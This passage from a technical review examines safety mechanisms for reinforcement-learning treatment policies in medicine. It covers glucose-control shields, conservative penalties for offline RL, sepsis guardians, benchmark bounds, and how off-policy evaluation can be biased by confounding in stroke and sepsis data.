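The shield discourages risky actions without banning them, by subtracting 5, 10 or 15 from their log-probability. Subtracting even 5 cuts an action's odds by a factor of about 150. This works well when some of the checked actions look safe and others don't. If they all look risky, the shield cuts them all by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same and actions it never checked become more likely. This is common under the published formula, which takes the highest glucose value from the present moment onwards, so every checked action fails the check once glucose is above the upper threshold.

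The shield also applies fixed rules at some glucose levels. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy to recommend sugar and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it switches off the forecast check, because small forecast errors in this range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. A patient in this range is close to a dangerous low or already in one, and depends on the original policy and the simulator's ban on insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

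### The ten-point margin

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the forecast check. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high at any point in the next two hours. If the shield rejects any action whose forecast falls below 70 + ε, then after an action it accepts, the patient's glucose stays at or above 70 for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because an accepted action's lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε, so an error of at most ε still leaves glucose at or above 70.

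With a threshold of 80, ε is 10. A dose whose lowest forecast is 83 passes, but if that forecast is 15 points too high, the true low is 68 and the patient has low blood glucose. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes an error of at most 10 points. For a new patient, the guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence that the forecast error stays within that limit.

The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. A system that makes one decision every five minutes makes 2,016 a week, so even with α at 1%, about 20 of them could lead to a low without violating the guarantee.

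In Kwon and colleagues' main test, the forecaster's root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 4.4 mg/dL. They set the margin at roughly twice that, 10 mg/dL. The mean absolute error in the same test was 2.8 mg/dL, but in an appendix it ranges from 8 to 30 mg/dL across the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type. It exceeds the margin in five of them, and for children with type 1 diabetes it is three times the margin. The paper does not explain why the appendix errors are so much larger. It also does not estimate α, the chance that a forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high.

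It is unclear whether the forecaster was tested on new patients. According to the appendices, the team trained it on 15 days of simulated records from each age group and tested it on 5 other days. They don't mention keeping any patients out of its training, although one appendix refers to an "unseen test set". If the forecaster was trained on data from patients 2 to 10, the shield had the benefit of patient data that the policies were not trained on, and the results would overstate how well it protects new patients.

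Forecasts for real patients are less accurate. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, trained seven forecasters on data from four clinical trials and tested them on patients held out of training. For forecasts an hour ahead, the root-mean-square error was between 22 and 35 mg/dL. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high at least about a third of the time. A 10 mg/dL margin therefore looks narrow, although errors may be smaller when glucose is low, and the study did not test BA-NODE.

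A shield also has to predict what a different dose would do, which is harder than predicting what will happen under usual care. Insulin controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a forecaster used in a safety check can learn to associate insulin with high glucose, the same confounding problem found in treatment records. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulations, six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction more than 90% of the time when the pump's continuous background insulin changed. Several did better with single doses, the kind that Kwon and colleagues' shield checks, and the best got the direction right 86% of the time. Yet none picked the best single dose in more than 31% of cases.

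The forecast has an advantage over a penalty because it is in mg/dL. A clinic could compare it with the patient's actual readings two hours later and measure the errors, at least for the doses the patient received. Conformal prediction could then set the margin from those errors.

### Gains and failures of the shield

The shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95.1% and PPO-Lag's by 14.2 points to 93.0%. In type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO lost less than a point. The shield works on the probabilities that the policy supplies, so it could do little to improve PCPO, whose time in range stayed below 46% in every type of diabetes.

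The results were less consistent in type 2 diabetes without a pump. PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag raised time in range by 4.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points, but glucose also became more variable, with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rising by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue sugar, which ends a low but makes glucose jump. The event rates for TRPO-Lag are consistent with that explanation, since low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% while high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. Many patients would accept that trade-off, but a 14% rate of low-glucose events is still far from safe.

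Averages can hide bad cases here too. In the same group, the shield cut CPO's average rate of low-glucose events from 16.5% to 9.7%, but the standard deviation afterwards was 16.6. If these figures summarise the study's three training runs, one run had a rate of about 29% and the other two were near zero. A hospital would deploy only one trained policy, and its rate could be far above the average.

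A much simpler shield prevented low glucose better than the forecasting shield. It stops insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, gives sugar when glucose is below 70, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the forecasting shield. However, it raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the forecasting shield lowered it to 0.2%. The forecasting shield also had the better overall risk index, 3.2 against 6.0. For a patient who has had seizures from low glucose, the simpler shield might be the better choice.

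The forecasting shield intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm. A rate of 28% is about 80 interventions a day, which is too many to show an on-screen warning each time.

### Other insulin controllers

Baldisseri and colleagues also found that results varied from patient to patient. With the self-adjusting multiplier, their first virtual adult spent 4.3% of the time below 90, within the 5% limit. The average across all ten virtual adults was 7.5%, which exceeded the limit but was about half the 15.6% for a controller trained without constraints. Baldisseri and colleagues don't say whether the other nine took part in training, so the comparison is less clear than the one by Kwon and colleagues.

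The second controller applies a limit at every step instead of on average. It uses a simple model of the patient to predict the next glucose value, and training penalises any dose that brings the patient's glucose too quickly towards the floor of 90. If the permitted approach is 10% of the remaining distance per minute, a patient at 110 may fall by at most 2 points in the next minute. Time below 90 averaged 3.6% across the ten adults, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the multiplier. Limiting each step therefore seems to protect unusual patients better than limiting the average, though this method also relies on accurate model predictions.

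Another approach is to let the controller learn from the patient it will treat. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) gave each virtual adult 30 days of warm-up before a 14-day test. This avoids testing the controller on a patient it has not seen, but a real patient would need protection during the first 30 days, when the controller has the least data from that patient.

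All of these safety results for controllers come from simulated patients. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal testing of glucose controllers, which is a step before human trials. Kwon and colleagues changed the simulator, for example by doubling the rate at which patients with type 1 diabetes absorb carbohydrates, so the FDA's acceptance may not extend to their version. They warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong. In their main tests, the system knew when the next meal was due and the patient followed every recommendation that the simulator allowed.

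## Penalties for departing from recorded treatment

The insulin controllers could try doses on virtual patients and learn from the results. A system that learns only from hospital records has no data showing that an untried dose is bad, and without some correction it tends to choose untried doses. Developers counter this with penalties that keep the policy close to what doctors did.

### Why untried treatments look good

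Most of these systems estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s* and choosing well from then on. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum runs over every treatment a′, including those no doctor gave in that state. The system has to estimate the value of those treatments by extrapolating from other patients and treatments. Some of its estimates are too high and some too low, and the maximum picks out the high ones. Suppose 25 doses are all worth 50 points, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will average about 70. Training then copies the extra 20 points into the value of the previous treatment, then into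 the one before that, and so on back through the stay.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error. Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that the error stays and spreads when the set of records is fixed.

Extrapolation error can have a large effect. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used data from 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the system chose among 13 options, such as leaving the drugs unchanged or starting a new one. A standard deep RL system with no protection against extrapolation error agreed with the doctor at only 1.5% of visits. When blood sugar was above target, it recommended stronger treatment 97.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for doctors.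 Doctors may well have been too slow to act, but the system also broke safety rules. It recommended starting an SGLT2 inhibitor (a common diabetes drug) at 12% of the visits where poor kidney function ruled out starting one.

### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known remedy. It adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

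α × (average Q under μ − average Q under β)

β(a|s) is the share of similar patients to whom doctors gave treatment *a*, and μ(a|s) is a set of weights favouring the treatments that the system currently rates highly. Minimising the term lowers the value of treatments that the system favours more than doctors did, and raises the value of those that doctors favoured more. The number α sets the strength of the effect.

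If each treatment has its own separate value and μ is held fixed, the version of the loss that Nambiar and colleagues use has its minimum at

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1).

In a hypothetical choice between two drugs, doctors gave drug A to 90% of similar patients, of whom 70% survived, and drug B to the other 10%, of whom 85% survived. If the difference is real, and survival scores +1 and death −1, each percentage point of survival is worth 0.02, so B is better by 0.30. When the two estimates tie, μ gives each drug a weight of one half, and the formula subtracts 4α from B's estimate and adds 0.44α to A's. B therefore ranks higher only if its advantage exceeds 4.44α.

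With α at 0.1, the lowest setting that Nambiar and colleagues tried, B would need an advantage of 0.44, or 22 percentage points of survival, to be recommended. The system would therefore recommend A, and 15 more patients in every 100 would die than if it recommended B. With α at 1, it would recommend A even if A killed everyone and B saved everyone. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the penalty depends on the share of patients who received the drug, not their number. Neural networks share information between patients and treatments, so these thresholds don't carry over exactly to real systems, but the penalty still favours common treatments.

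That pull was visible in Singapore, where doctors made no change at 64% of all visits, including 51% of those where blood sugar was above target. With α at 1, conservative Q-learning agreed with doctors at 62.5% of visits. It recommended stronger treatment at 37.8% of above-target visits, slightly less often than the doctors did. Lowering α to 0.1 raised the rate of stronger recommendations to 57.5%. Resampling the records so that all 13 options appeared equally often raised it to 76.1%.

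Staying close to the records had preserved some of the doctors' caution along with their inertia, and resampling also weakened that caution. One guideline rules out starting a sulphonylurea, which can cause low blood sugar, in patients over 70. The system broke this rule at 1.3% of the relevant visits with α at 1 and at 6.9% after resampling, compared with 1.9% for doctors.

### Allowed lists and KL penalties

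Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced in the 2018 paper on extrapolation error, removes unfamiliar treatments from consideration. When the options form a fixed list, it picks the treatment with the highest Q among those that satisfy

β(a|s) > τ × (the largest β in that state).

With τ at 0.3, drug B is excluded because doctors gave it only 0.11 times as often as drug A. It stays excluded whether its estimated value is inflated or correct. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced all the data, even methods designed for fixed data sets failed to outperform that policy. Those tests used video games, but they suggest that limits on departing from recorded actions can leave little room for improvement.

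A softer method charges the policy for differing from doctors overall. It maximises

average Q under π − λ × KL(π‖β), where KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / β(a|s)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the policy π copies the doctors exactly. It is about 4.6 if the policy always recommends a treatment that doctors gave 1% of the time, and infinite if doctors never gave it. For fixed Q values, the best policy gives each treatment a probability proportional to β(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Drug B becomes more likely than drug A once its Q value is higher by more than λ log 9, or about 2.2λ. The penalty grows with the logarithm of a treatment's rarity, so it penalizes rare options less heavily than conservative Q-learning does.

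How closely the penalty holds a policy to the records depends on its weight, λ. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, selected a KL weight of 0.0005 for a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. If that weight works like λ above, it would hardly restrain the policy, because the penalty for always recommending a treatment that clinicians gave 1% of the time would be only about 0.002 points per decision. By comparison, the policy's estimated total return was 9 to 18 points, depending on the estimator, and exceeded the clinicians' by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

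### Penalising the model's errors

Other systems first learn a model that predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment, and then train the policy on simulated patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way searches for actions with high predicted returns, so it finds the places where the model errs in its favour. Model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO) therefore reduces the predicted reward r̂ wherever the model may be wrong:

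r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Ideally, u would be the gap between the predicted response and the real one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this gap because the real response is unknown, so it has to be estimated. Developers usually train several models and use either their disagreement or the spread of outcomes they predict. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) explains that with well-calibrated estimates and a well-chosen λ, the policy should only improve on existing practice, but adds that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data contain it.

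In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used two simulated robots to test whether u tracks the true error, comparing six versions of the penalty. They measured the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if the penalty orders the errors perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict their order. On data that other policies had collected, four versions scored between 0.71 and 0.82, and the other two between 0.03 and 0.36.

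In a harder test, the researchers trained policies without any penalty, picked the five that most exploited the model's errors, and replayed their actions in the true simulator. On one robot, the best score fell from 0.82 to 0.61. The penalty was a poorer guide when policies exploited the model's errors, which is what it is meant to prevent. Successful versions of the penalty could also assign very low uncertainty to data far from anything in training, so a low penalty doesn't show that a patient resembles those in the training data.

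According to Lu and colleagues, MOPO's original penalty uses the largest amount of noise that any of the models predicts, which is aleatoric uncertainty. This is another problem in medicine because a treatment with variable results could receive a high penalty even if the records contained thousands of cases.

A penalty can also rank errors well without matching their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published group of five models of a four-legged robot. Over forecasts of 100 steps, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. But a band of one standard deviation around the forecast, which should contain the true value about 68% of the time, contained it 4.6% of the time. This happened partly because the software fed every model the group's average prediction at each step, so the models couldn't drift apart as their shared error grew.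 Letting each model continue from its own predictions raised the band's coverage to 33%.

A larger λ can correct a penalty that is too small by a constant factor, but no single λ can correct a shortfall that grows with the length of the forecast. Singh didn't train a policy, so it is unknown how much the shortfall would harm one. In a separate robot experiment, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty did nothing useful, while one trained with it still performed poorly in the harder setting. The replay test can't be run on hospital records, because they show the model's errors only for treatments that patients received.

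### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

None of these penalties measures harm. The example shows how each penalty applies to a rarely prescribed drug that saves lives and a commonly prescribed drug that causes deaths.

| Method | What it measures | Drug B (rare, 85% survive) | Drug A (common, 70% survive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | How much more the system favours a treatment than doctors did | Value lowered | Value raised |
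| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Whether doctors gave the treatment often enough | Removed | Kept |
| KL penalty | How far the policy's choices differ from the doctors' | High cost | Low cost |
| Model-error penalty | How far models disagree, or how much outcomes vary | High cost if the models disagree | Low cost if they agree |

There are good reasons to penalise B anyway. Its 85% survival rate could be luck if it came from seven patients, and a treatment may be rare because doctors know it is dangerous. But the penalties apply equally to a better drug that few doctors have adopted, and they don't discourage harmful treatments that doctors use routinely.

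A clinician would find the underlying count more useful than the penalty. A statement such as "Seven similar patients received this dose" is easy to understand, and someone can check it against the records, although the count depends on how the system defines "similar".

### A guardian for sepsis treatment

Conservative Q-learning evaluates treatments one at a time, but a series of ordinary doses can bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with OGSRL, which limits how often the policy reaches unfamiliar combinations of patient state and treatment. Yan, Shen and colleagues tested it on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III.

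The out-of-distribution guardian detects these combinations. It estimates how densely the recorded cases cluster around each combination and marks combinations below a density threshold as outside the data. The developers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded cases falls below it. Training requires the expected number of visits to marked combinations to stay below a limit, with later visits counting slightly less.

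A separate safety cost penalises blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, a sign of failing kidneys. Each has its own limit, and CPO, one of the algorithms from the insulin experiments, searches for the best policy within all the limits. Unlike the guardian, this cost measures harm to the patient, as forecast by the model.

Without the guardian, the CPO policy's doses were close to the doctors' in only 0.004% of decisions, and its vasopressor doses changed about 12 times as much from step to step. With the guardian, agreement rose to 55% and the step-to-step changes matched the doctors'. In simulation, the full system also reduced time with unsafe oxygen levels by 50% and time with unsafe urine output by 20%. A version with the guardian but no safety cost reduced time with unsafe urine output by 19%.

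Yan and colleagues' main result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under clinicians to 1.38% under the policy. The result comes from simulation, and no patient received the treatments the policy chose. Yan and colleagues started from the states of real patients in the test set, let the policy choose a treatment, and predicted the next state from the most similar past cases. They repeated this until the simulated patient died or the simulation ended. The policy had trained in a similar simulator, so any errors the two simulators shared could make it look better than it is.

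Another reason for doubt is that the 13 features in the state include oxygen, bilirubin and urine output but not blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to raise. The model could therefore match a patient whose pressure is already high with past patients who needed the drug, and the guardian could accept the dose as familiar.

Matching the records more closely didn't always lower the estimated risk either. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with doctors from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%. That rise was larger than the standard deviation across training runs, with or without the guardian.

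Yan and colleagues prove that a policy within the guardian's limit will, with high probability, stay for a set number of steps inside the region that the data cover. The proof applies to a boundary made from polynomials, but the experiments approximated this boundary with the density estimate. The proof also does not show whether the treatments inside the boundary were good. The researchers acknowledge that the method may block treatments better than those in the records, and that a statistical boundary is hard to explain to clinicians.

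### Geometric pessimism

Wanjari's method, geometric pessimism, measures unfamiliarity as distance. It represents each recorded patient state and treatment as a point and calculates the average distance to the 10 nearest other points. The 30% of records in the densest regions incur no penalty. For the rest, the reward becomes

r − λ × U,

where U is the distance beyond the 30% cut-off, divided by a measure of how much the distances vary. The weight λ also rises with distance, up to four times its lowest value.

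The method calculates all the penalties before training begins, which makes it fast enough to run on a laptop. This is possible only because it scores just the treatments in the records. The underlying algorithm, implicit Q-learning, already avoids estimating values for untried treatments. The penalty adds a deduction for unusual cases that did occur, and 70% of the recorded decisions lie beyond the cut-off. The system therefore learns less from cases in which an unusual treatment saved an unusual patient.

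Wanjari proves that a large enough distance penalty keeps the estimated value at or below the true one. The proof assumes that the true value changes gradually with distance, and that λ exceeds a threshold that depends on how fast it changes. Nobody knows that threshold for sepsis. In medicine, the true value can also change abruptly, as when a penicillin allergy makes a routine antibiotic fatal to one of two patients whose records otherwise look alike.

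On the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the penalty reduced overall agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2%, but raised agreement in the last few steps of a stay from 75.0% to 86.4%. Wanjari presents the second change as evidence of safety, but those last steps include the final treatments of patients who died, and agreeing with those treatments doesn't show that they were right. By the system's own estimates, its choices were worth slightly more than the clinicians' with the penalty (+0.014) and slightly less without it (−0.017). The study didn't measure mortality or harm.

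### What the records can settle about sepsis policies

Penalties for unfamiliar treatments would matter less if researchers could work out what those treatments do. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (November 2026) showed how much conclusions about those effects depend on assumptions. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a widely used test environment that other researchers built from MIMIC-III. It has 17,825 combinations of 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of these appear more than 20 times in the records. The developers of ICU-Sepsis classed the other 15,587 (87%) as unsupported and had to invent what happens after them.

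By default, the software assumes that an unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported ones in the same state. It also offers a second rule, under which any unsupported treatment kills the patient. Survival scores 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is the share of patients who survive.

Under the averaging rule, a policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Under the death rule, the random policy's value falls to 0.008 and the clinicians' to 0.416. The clinicians' value falls so much because 48% of patients receive at least one rare, unsupported treatment, even though such treatments make up only 12% of the clinicians' decisions.

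Alif and colleagues use the two rules as limits on a policy's value, without trying to decide which is right. The death rule gives a lower bound, because no treatment can do worse than kill every patient. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if unsupported treatments have no hidden benefit. This assumption means that giving one once and then returning to the policy would actually be no better than giving the average supported treatment. Drug B would violate the assumption if it had too few records to count as supported.

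Without that assumption, every unsupported treatment might save the patient, so the upper bound is the lower bound plus the chance that a patient receives at least one such treatment. For clinicians, that is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

| Policy | Chance of an unsupported treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
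| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Conservative Q-learning, unrestricted | 3.6% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The researchers certify that one policy beats another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. They can certify that the restricted BCQ policy beats the unrestricted one if they assume there is no hidden benefit (a lower bound of 0.803 against an upper bound of 0.802), but not without that assumption (0.803 against 0.838). They can certify that the best supported policy beats the unrestricted BCQ policy with or without the assumption.

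Alif and colleagues compared 19 policies, including the clinicians' own. Assuming there is no hidden benefit, 11 of the others are certified to beat the clinicians. Without that assumption, none is certified to beat either the clinicians or random treatment. Even the best supported policy, at 0.875, falls short of the 0.892 that clinicians might be achieving if their rare choices always worked.

A larger test used 50 policies on each of 50 simulated data sets. It certified 53.5% of comparisons without the assumption, but most of those were between two policies that never use unsupported treatments, so the invented outcomes didn't affect them. Where at least one policy did use such treatments, only 6.6% of comparisons were certified.

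The figure is so low because the policies' scores are close together and the uncertainty in them is large. Unrestricted conservative Q-learning assigns an unsupported treatment to only 3.6% of patients, but its value could be anywhere from 0.762 to 0.798, a range wider than the gap between many of the policies in the study.

The share rises from 6.6% to 46.3% if rare treatments are assumed to have no hidden benefit, but only to 24.9% if they are assumed to have a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. For the unrestricted BCQ policy, that tenth is a survival increase of just 0.4 percentage points.

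The analysis also shows that a benchmark of this kind is a poor test of the penalties, because its rule for unsupported treatments determines in advance how much a penalty can help. Under the averaging rule, any policy that uses unsupported treatments has a counterpart that uses only supported ones and scores exactly the same. Departing from the records therefore does not in itself lower a policy's score, which is how random treatment can score as well as the clinicians. Under the death rule, every departure is fatal, so avoiding them is always best.

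Alif and colleagues tested their method on a simpler sepsis simulator whose true rules they knew. When they used the exact effects of the supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the assumption. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Most of these errors involved two policies that used only supported treatments, so the cause was limited data about common treatments. In another artificial environment, where they gave rare treatments a hidden benefit, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

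Missing patient information caused more errors in one test. When the researchers hid each simulated patient's diabetes status, which the simulated doctor could see, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients, which can hide differences that their doctors acted on, and the bounds don't account for that error.

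## Judging a penalised policy from old patient records

Alif and colleagues could count their wrong conclusions because they knew the rules of their simulator. Developers who work from hospital records can't check their conclusions this way. They usually support a claim of safety with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under another one. If a penalised policy scores at least as well as the doctors did, they take that as a sign that the penalty worked. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare and found that 45 relied entirely on off-policy evaluation. Two used a simulator, and three tested their policy on patients.

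### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Each patient's weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π is the chance that the policy gives the recorded treatment and β is the chance that doctors give it. The usual version then takes a weighted average of the patients' total rewards G:

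estimated value = Σ wG / Σ w

Suppose 1,000 patients each face three choices between a common drug and a rare one. Doctors pick the rare drug 10% of the time and the policy would pick it 90% of the time. On average, the weights come out like this:

| Times the patient got the rare drug | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
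| 1 | 243 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 729 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

One patient accounts for almost three quarters of the total weight. Assuming 80% of the other patients survived, the policy's estimated survival rate is 95% if that patient lived and 22% if not.

The effective sample size (ESS) measures this concentration. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula:

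ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If all 1,000 weights were equal, the ESS would be 1,000, but in the example it is 1.9. A low ESS is good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores how much the outcomes vary. *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Dutta, Liu and Tang) argues that researchers overinterpret the ESS, which only approximates an estimate's reliability.

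Researchers can limit the weights in several ways, but each changes what they are estimating. Sun and Tang score a mixture that follows the policy's recommendation 90% of the time and imitates doctors the other 10%, so that a single mismatch doesn't reduce a patient's weight to zero. The score therefore measures the mixture rather than the policy alone. Researchers also have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) sets a minimum of 0.0001 for these probabilities, which still lets one decision multiply a patient's weight by about 10,000.

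### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights by learning the value of a fixed policy. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

This resembles the training rule for a new policy, except that it values the next state using the treatment the policy would choose there, π(s′), instead of the treatment with the highest estimated value. Averaging the learned values over patients' starting states gives the value of the policy.

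FQE uses every record, so its estimates vary less than those from importance sampling, but it has to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from what doctors did. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes a version that starts from FQE's values and corrects them with weighted patient records.

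Methods for judging policies from old patient records can fail to show which policy is better. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared conservative Q-learning, BCQ and plain imitation of doctors, and got overlapping confidence intervals with both importance sampling and FQE. *Position* (2024), a critique of RL for treatment decisions, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data. The algorithms' performance changed with the evaluation method and the problem design, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than they did.

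### A stroke policy that seemed to improve

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how adding a penalty can strengthen this evidence without improving the policy. The data came from a registry of stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 people admitted since April 2018 with an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning chose among six drug strategies for preventing clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

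The reward depended on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was minus the score divided by 6, with 0.3 subtracted if the patient died and 0.1 added if the score was 0 or 1. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimated the policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048).

Rhee then added a natural safety penalty, subtracting 0.2 from the reward whenever a patient's stroke symptoms worsened markedly within 72 hours. With this penalty, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). To test the result, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 items that excluded treatment. The new reward compared the actual score with the predicted one, so a severely ill patient who did better than expected earned a positive reward. Rhee adjusted the penalty for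 early deterioration in the same way.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed from outcome, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed from outcome, penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
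| Prognosis removed from outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

Removing prognosis from both parts of the reward left a gain of 0.0025, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Removing it from the outcome alone made the policy look worse than the doctors. A researcher who had tried only one of these rewards could have reported a benefit, a harm or no difference, depending on which one.

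All the effects are tiny. One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to a reward of about 0.167, so even an effect of 0.0101 is roughly 0.06 of a point. Rhee treats a full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

### How illness gets into the score

Sicker patients tend to get more intensive treatment and to do worse whichever treatment they get. Suppose two treatments both have no effect, and 90% of mild patients recover but only 40% of severe ones. Doctors give the more intensive treatment to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones.

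Of the 100 patients given intensive treatment, 50 recovered (32 severe and 18 mild). Of the 100 given the gentler treatment, 80 recovered. An evaluation that ignored severity would predict 80% recovery for a policy that always chose the gentler treatment, compared with 65% under the doctors' choices. Subtracting the outcome expected from each patient's severity removes this apparent advantage, because both groups recovered at exactly the expected rate.

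*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this kind of bias in learned sepsis policies. The policies tended to avoid aggressive treatment because the patients who received it were more likely to die.

The stroke system's 421 inputs included information on severity, so a perfect evaluation would have compared patients of similar severity. Subtracting a prediction fixed at admission would then have shifted every policy's value by the same amount and left the gap between policy and doctors unchanged. The gap shrank, which suggests that FQE had counted differences in how ill patients initially were as a benefit of the policy. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

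The three-month comparison doesn't completely isolate this effect, because the adjusted reward also dropped the 0.3 deduction for death and the 0.1 bonus. A one-year analysis of 35,744 patients isolates it better. The gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) when Rhee subtracted the same average score from every patient, but −0.0004 when Rhee subtracted each patient's own predicted score.

### Why the E-value check missed it

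The E-value is a common test of whether confounding could explain a result. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole effect. With the deterioration penalty, the stroke result had an E-value of 18.37, which makes it seem almost impossible that confounding could explain the result.

The E-value concerns factors missing from the analysis. Severity was in the records and entered the evaluation through the reward, so a high E-value offered no protection against bias from severity.

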